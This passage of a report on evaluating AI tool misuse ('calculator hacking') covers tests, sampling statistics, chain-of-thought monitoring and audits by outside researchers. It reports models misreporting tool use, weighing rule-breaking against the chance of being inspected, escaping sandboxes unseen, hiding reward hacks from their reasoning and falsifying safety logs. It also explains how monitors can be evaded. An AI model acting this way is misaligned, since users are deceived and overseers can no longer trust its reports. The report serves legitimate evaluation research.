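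Testing whether a model needs a tool takes many runs. If the model answers correctly in all 20 runs without the tool, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 100 correct runs, the upper limit falls to 3%. That may be low enough for trivia but not for medicine doses, so the evaluator has to set the threshold for each kind of task.

Checking whether a call fits its tool requires a written statement of what each tool is for. Ordinary tool descriptions mostly cover what a tool can do, which can include things it isn't meant for, such as using a browser to do sums through a search engine. The evaluator could also have the model state a purpose before each call, so that it can't adjust the purpose to suit the result. A program could then flag a call if its stated purpose is "find the hotel's current rate" but its input is "23 × 148". A model might choose its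 calls more carefully when it has to explain them, though, so some of the runs should leave this step out.

Checking a reply's explicit claims against the log isn't enough to establish truthful report, because OpenAI's definition of calculator hacking also covers a model that behaves as though it had searched without saying so. One test is to show several people the reply without the log and ask where they think the number came from. If most of them name a website and the log contains only a calculation, the reply is misleading. The app may contribute by displaying "Searched the web" whenever the browser runs, which will mislead users even if the reply is carefully worded.

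A model can also pass a permission test for the wrong reason. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives an example from a version of o3 that hadn't yet had safety training. Its instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. In its reasoning, the model considered breaking the rule, worked out that anyone who inspected the conversation would see the code run, and decided to comply. It might have decided differently if it had thought nobody would look. An evaluator could test for this by repeating the task and giving the model different information about who reads the logs.

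### Testing the browser sum

In the hotel example, the browser run where the model reported a sum as a lookup passes the usual checks on the answer and the format. The test for need flags the call if the model can do the sum itself, but it would also flag a calculator call that the model reported honestly.

To test whether the model's answer depends on the tool's result, the evaluator changes that result from 3,404 to 3,574. If the model repeats the wrong total, it passes a test that looks only for a changed answer but fails the stricter criterion in the table. If the model still answers 3,404, the evaluator has to look for signs that it noticed the conflict, such as a second call.

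The tests for fit and truthful report both catch the run. A permission test based on a list of allowed tools passes it, but one with a rule such as "use the browser only to find web pages" would catch it.

An evaluation needs both of the tests that catch the run, as a comparison with two similar runs shows. The table assumes that the model can do the sum itself and that it copies whatever the tool returns.

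| Test | Browser sum, reported as a lookup | Browser sum, reported as a sum | Calculator sum, reported as a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | pass | pass | pass |
| Need | fail | fail | fail |
| Fit | fail | fail | pass |
| Dependence (changed answer only) | pass | pass | pass |
| Truthful report | fail | pass | fail |
| Permission (allowed tools only) | pass | pass | pass |

Only the run in the first column is calculator hacking, and only that run fails on both fit and truthful report. The run in the second column is odd but harmless. The run in the third column misleads the user as much as the first does, but a monitor that looked only for arithmetic in the browser would miss it.

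### What existing tests cover

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, from which Wu and colleagues took their short factual questions, is one of the best-known tests of tool calls. Many of its tasks compare the name and arguments of a call with an accepted answer. This partly checks whether the tool fits the task, since a browser call fails if the accepted answer names a calculator, but it doesn't check what the model does with the result.

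Other tasks on the leaderboard offer only functions irrelevant to the request, and the model passes by not calling any of them. These tasks catch the most obvious unnecessary calls. But Wu and colleagues point out that models also overuse relevant tools, which is the harder problem in the hotel example. A browser is relevant to a question about a hotel stay, so these tasks wouldn't catch a model that used the browser to do the multiplication.

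Tests that grade the whole trajectory cover more of the properties. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 63.4% to 5.6% under Gurram's checker. If every attempt that passed this check had also passed the original one, about 91% of the original successes failed Gurram's check. Thaman's benchmark and Wainstock's test with the calculation tool can also identify correct answers that a model reached by improper means. The table shows which properties these and some other tests cover.

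| Test | Need | Fit | Dependence | Truthful report | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard, matching calls | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Berkeley leaderboard, irrelevant functions | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| Wu and colleagues, with and without the tool | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| Cheng and colleagues, replaced facts | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Gurram, calls and answers compared | no | partly | partly | partly | no |
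| Thaman, exploits | no | no | no | partly | partly |
| Wainstock, missing totals | no | no | partly | partly | yes |
| OpenAI, missing search tool | no | no | no | yes | no |

None of these tests covers all five, and fit gets the least attention. An evaluator could combine several, but would have to run them on the same attempts to identify a case like the browser sum, which is defined by two failures occurring together.

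Trajectory grading also produces errors, particularly when a language model does the grading. OpenAI found an example when it tested how well a monitor could interpret GPT-5.4's reasoning. In one set of tasks, the model's memory contained a hint. The model often mentioned the hint in its reasoning and appeared to use it, so the monitor flagged the attempt. A second grader looked at the answer and often judged that the hint hadn't affected it, in which case the flag counted as a false alarm. The two graders were measuring different things. An evaluation of dependence would have the same problem unless it recorded changes in the reasoning and the answer separately.

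### Verifiable records of tool results

A grader can only be as reliable as the log it reads. Usually the software that runs the tools writes the log, and the model can't change it. But if one agent passes on what another agent's tools returned, or a company gives its logs to an outside auditor, the recipient may want proof that the results are real.

Cryptographic signatures can provide this. The server that runs the tool uses a secret key to compute a short code from each call's identifier, input, result and time, and attaches the code to the result. The final answer then cites the identifier for each number it takes from a tool. A program checks that the code is valid and that the number appears in the result. If a model invents a result, it can't produce a valid code, and if anyone edits the log afterwards, the code no longer matches.

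This would catch the invented results that Transluce and Gurram found, and it would provide part of the provenance for every answer. It would cover little of what else an evaluation has to check. A signature proves that a tool returned 3,404, but not that the model needed the tool or used the number. The browser sum would have a valid signature. The checking program would catch the false account only if the signed record included the input and something compared that input with the reply.

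### How many conversations it takes

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of finding at least one case in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a test with 1,000 prompts has only about a 30% chance of containing at least one case of calculator hacking, so finding none is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. An evaluator who wants to know what triggers the behaviour might want ten cases.

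| Cases per 100,000 replies | Chance of a case in 1,000 | Replies for a 95% chance of one case | Replies for a 95% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322.3 (a likely minimum for GPT-5.1) | 96% | 930 | 4,900 |
| 35.2 (GPT-5.4) | 30% | 8,500 | 45,000 |
| 11.0 (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 27,000 | 143,000 |

Williams and colleagues also used ten cases as their minimum, assuming that their audit would find any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% risk of missing any of them, which gave a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000. A kind of misbehaviour occurring at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average. The calculation is sound, but the assumption that ten cases are always enough is untested.

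Comparing models takes even more data. An evaluator would need about 62,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 50% increase, from 35.2 to 52.8, would take about 220,000 replies from each.

An evaluator can reduce these numbers by sampling more heavily where the behaviour is likely, then correcting for this when calculating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare, serious failures. For calculator hacking, suppose that requests involving a sum make up 2% of conversations but lead to 80% of the cases. The rate among those requests would be about 1,400 per 100,000, so sampling about 1,100 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least ten cases. The evaluator would still need some ordinary conversations to find the other 20% and to check the guess about where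 cases occur.

### False alarms

Rare behaviour is also hard to grade, because even an accurate grader can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a grader catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies. In 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, it would catch about 32 of the 35 cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags would be right. For nine in ten flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 28,000 harmless replies.

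Showing that a grader is that accurate is also difficult. Even if the grader made no mistakes in the test, the evaluator would need to check it on about 85,000 harmless replies to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was low enough. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000.

An easier solution for calculator hacking is to have a program discard every reply without a browser call before the grader sees it. If the model uses the browser in one reply out of 20, this leaves 5,000 of the 100,000 replies, and the same grader would raise only about five false alarms. About 86% of its flags would be right. A stricter filter could keep only browser calls that contain a sum, although it would miss sums written in words. The 132 flagged conversations are also few enough for people to check by hand.

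An evaluator who only wants the overall rate can subtract the expected false alarms, but small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate change the estimate a lot. In the example without the filter, the grader flags about 132 replies per 100,000. Subtracting 100 false alarms and correcting for missed cases gives the true rate of 35.2 per 100,000. If the evaluator assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.12% instead of 0.1%, the estimate falls to 13.

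### Reading the model's reasoning

A log records what a model did, and the model's written reasoning may show why. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that such monitoring misses some cases and may not remain possible. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, monitors that could read the model's reasoning were substantially better than monitors limited to its actions and final outputs.

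Some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to identify without reading the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues define fabricated facts as information that the model presents as true even though its reasoning indicates otherwise. A grader who can't see the reasoning can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. The tool call and the reply may be enough to identify calculator hacking, so there the reasoning would mainly help to explain why the model chose the browser.

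This source of evidence is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on its tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It concluded that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

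The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding to send a sum to the browser takes far less thought than solving such a problem, so a model could easily do it without any sign of the decision in its written reasoning.

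Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. In March, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.4 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Both tests measure what models can do on request. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

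Watching only a model's actions has limits too. The institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result suggests that a capable model can disguise what a tool call is for, at least when it has a reason to. A model that types "23 × 148" into a search box isn't hiding the sum, but a test that relies on recognising such queries might soon stop working if models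 had an incentive to hide them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models' initial training improves, they get better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

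### Whether to train on the check

If a developer uses a test that detects tool misuse as a training reward, the model can learn to pass the test without improving its behaviour. If that happens, the developer loses a way of measuring the problem.

This happened by accident at Google, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

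If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned became only about a tenth less common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the first run's penalty caused the silence. It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released.

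The result is a strong argument against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but a weaker one against penalising the misuse itself. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by writing less, whereas the easiest way to avoid a penalty for putting sums in the browser is to stop putting them there. Cursor's fix for broken calls worked on this principle, since the log shows whether a call is broken. A model could still get around the penalty for sums by typing "cost of 23 nights at 148 euros", which a program looking for multiplication signs would miss.

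A reasonable compromise is to train on checks that use the log and the final reply, and keep other checks for evaluation only. For example, a developer could reward replies that describe the model's calls correctly, and reserve the reasoning monitor and the altered results for testing. Training then won't correct problems that only the reserved checks can detect. This seems acceptable for occasional idle calls. It would be harder to accept for a serious failure, but the developer could still look for the cause in the training data or the reward, as Cursor did, without rewarding the model for passing those checks.

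Reserving a check doesn't protect it completely, because if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the check still affects which model gets released. If 20 equally bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. OpenAI raises a related concern that developers who turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into tests, and then improve their models on those tests, could favour models that avoid getting caught.

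It can be hard to tell what a model has learned after training. In an OpenAI test that tempts models to falsify safety logs, an early version of o3 reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The released version may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the monitoring. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell the difference.

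### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers usually have to work with public conversations and without a model's full reasoning. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well this works for five OpenAI models by comparing results from about 100,000 WildChat conversations with private data.

GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate on WildChat conversations as in real use. This is encouraging because WildChat is older than the behaviour, and an outsider with a similar set-up could have found the hacking without access to OpenAI's data.

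Across all the models and kinds of misbehaviour, the estimates were much rougher, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. For a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000, that means an estimate anywhere from about 3 to about 390. Hiding the reasoning from the grader again raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The grader could still see the tool calls, which matter more than the reasoning for calculator hacking.

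Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours they connect with agents, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, than for the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, because these are six of the study's eight misaligned behaviours and would have pushed the average far higher. A separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse predictions for the six, so their errors are probably larger, though it is unclear by how much. A likely reason is that WildChat contains little that calls for tools. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

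The method also works on other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The researchers warn that both methods may partly measure general quality. The test is also too small and too broad to measure calculator hacking. At GPT-5.4's rate, 10,000 replies would contain three or four cases, mixed in with other kinds of misalignment.

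Cost is unlikely to be a major obstacle. In Wu and colleagues' main search task, letting GPT-5.5 decide when to search cost less than seven dollars for 500 questions. At that price, 45,000 prompts would cost about 600 dollars, although longer answers and grading would add to this.

Outsiders would find it more practical to write prompts that invite the behaviour, such as questions that contain a sum and mention something a model could look up. They can connect a model to their own browser and calculator, which gives them a full record of the calls and lets them remove the tools or alter the results. They could then run all five tests without seeing the model's reasoning. This would show which models misuse tools under the same conditions, but not how often it happens in a product. Even OpenAI's own simulation got that rate badly wrong for GPT-5.4.

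Outsiders need developers' help to measure rates in products. Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to check public datasets against their private data, using conversations that people have agreed to share. Without releasing any conversations, developers could also publish the share of replies that use each tool and the grader's error rate on a sample that people have checked. Readers could then work out how much of the rise from 11.0 to 35.2 came from GPT-5.4 using its browser more often, and how much could be false alarms.
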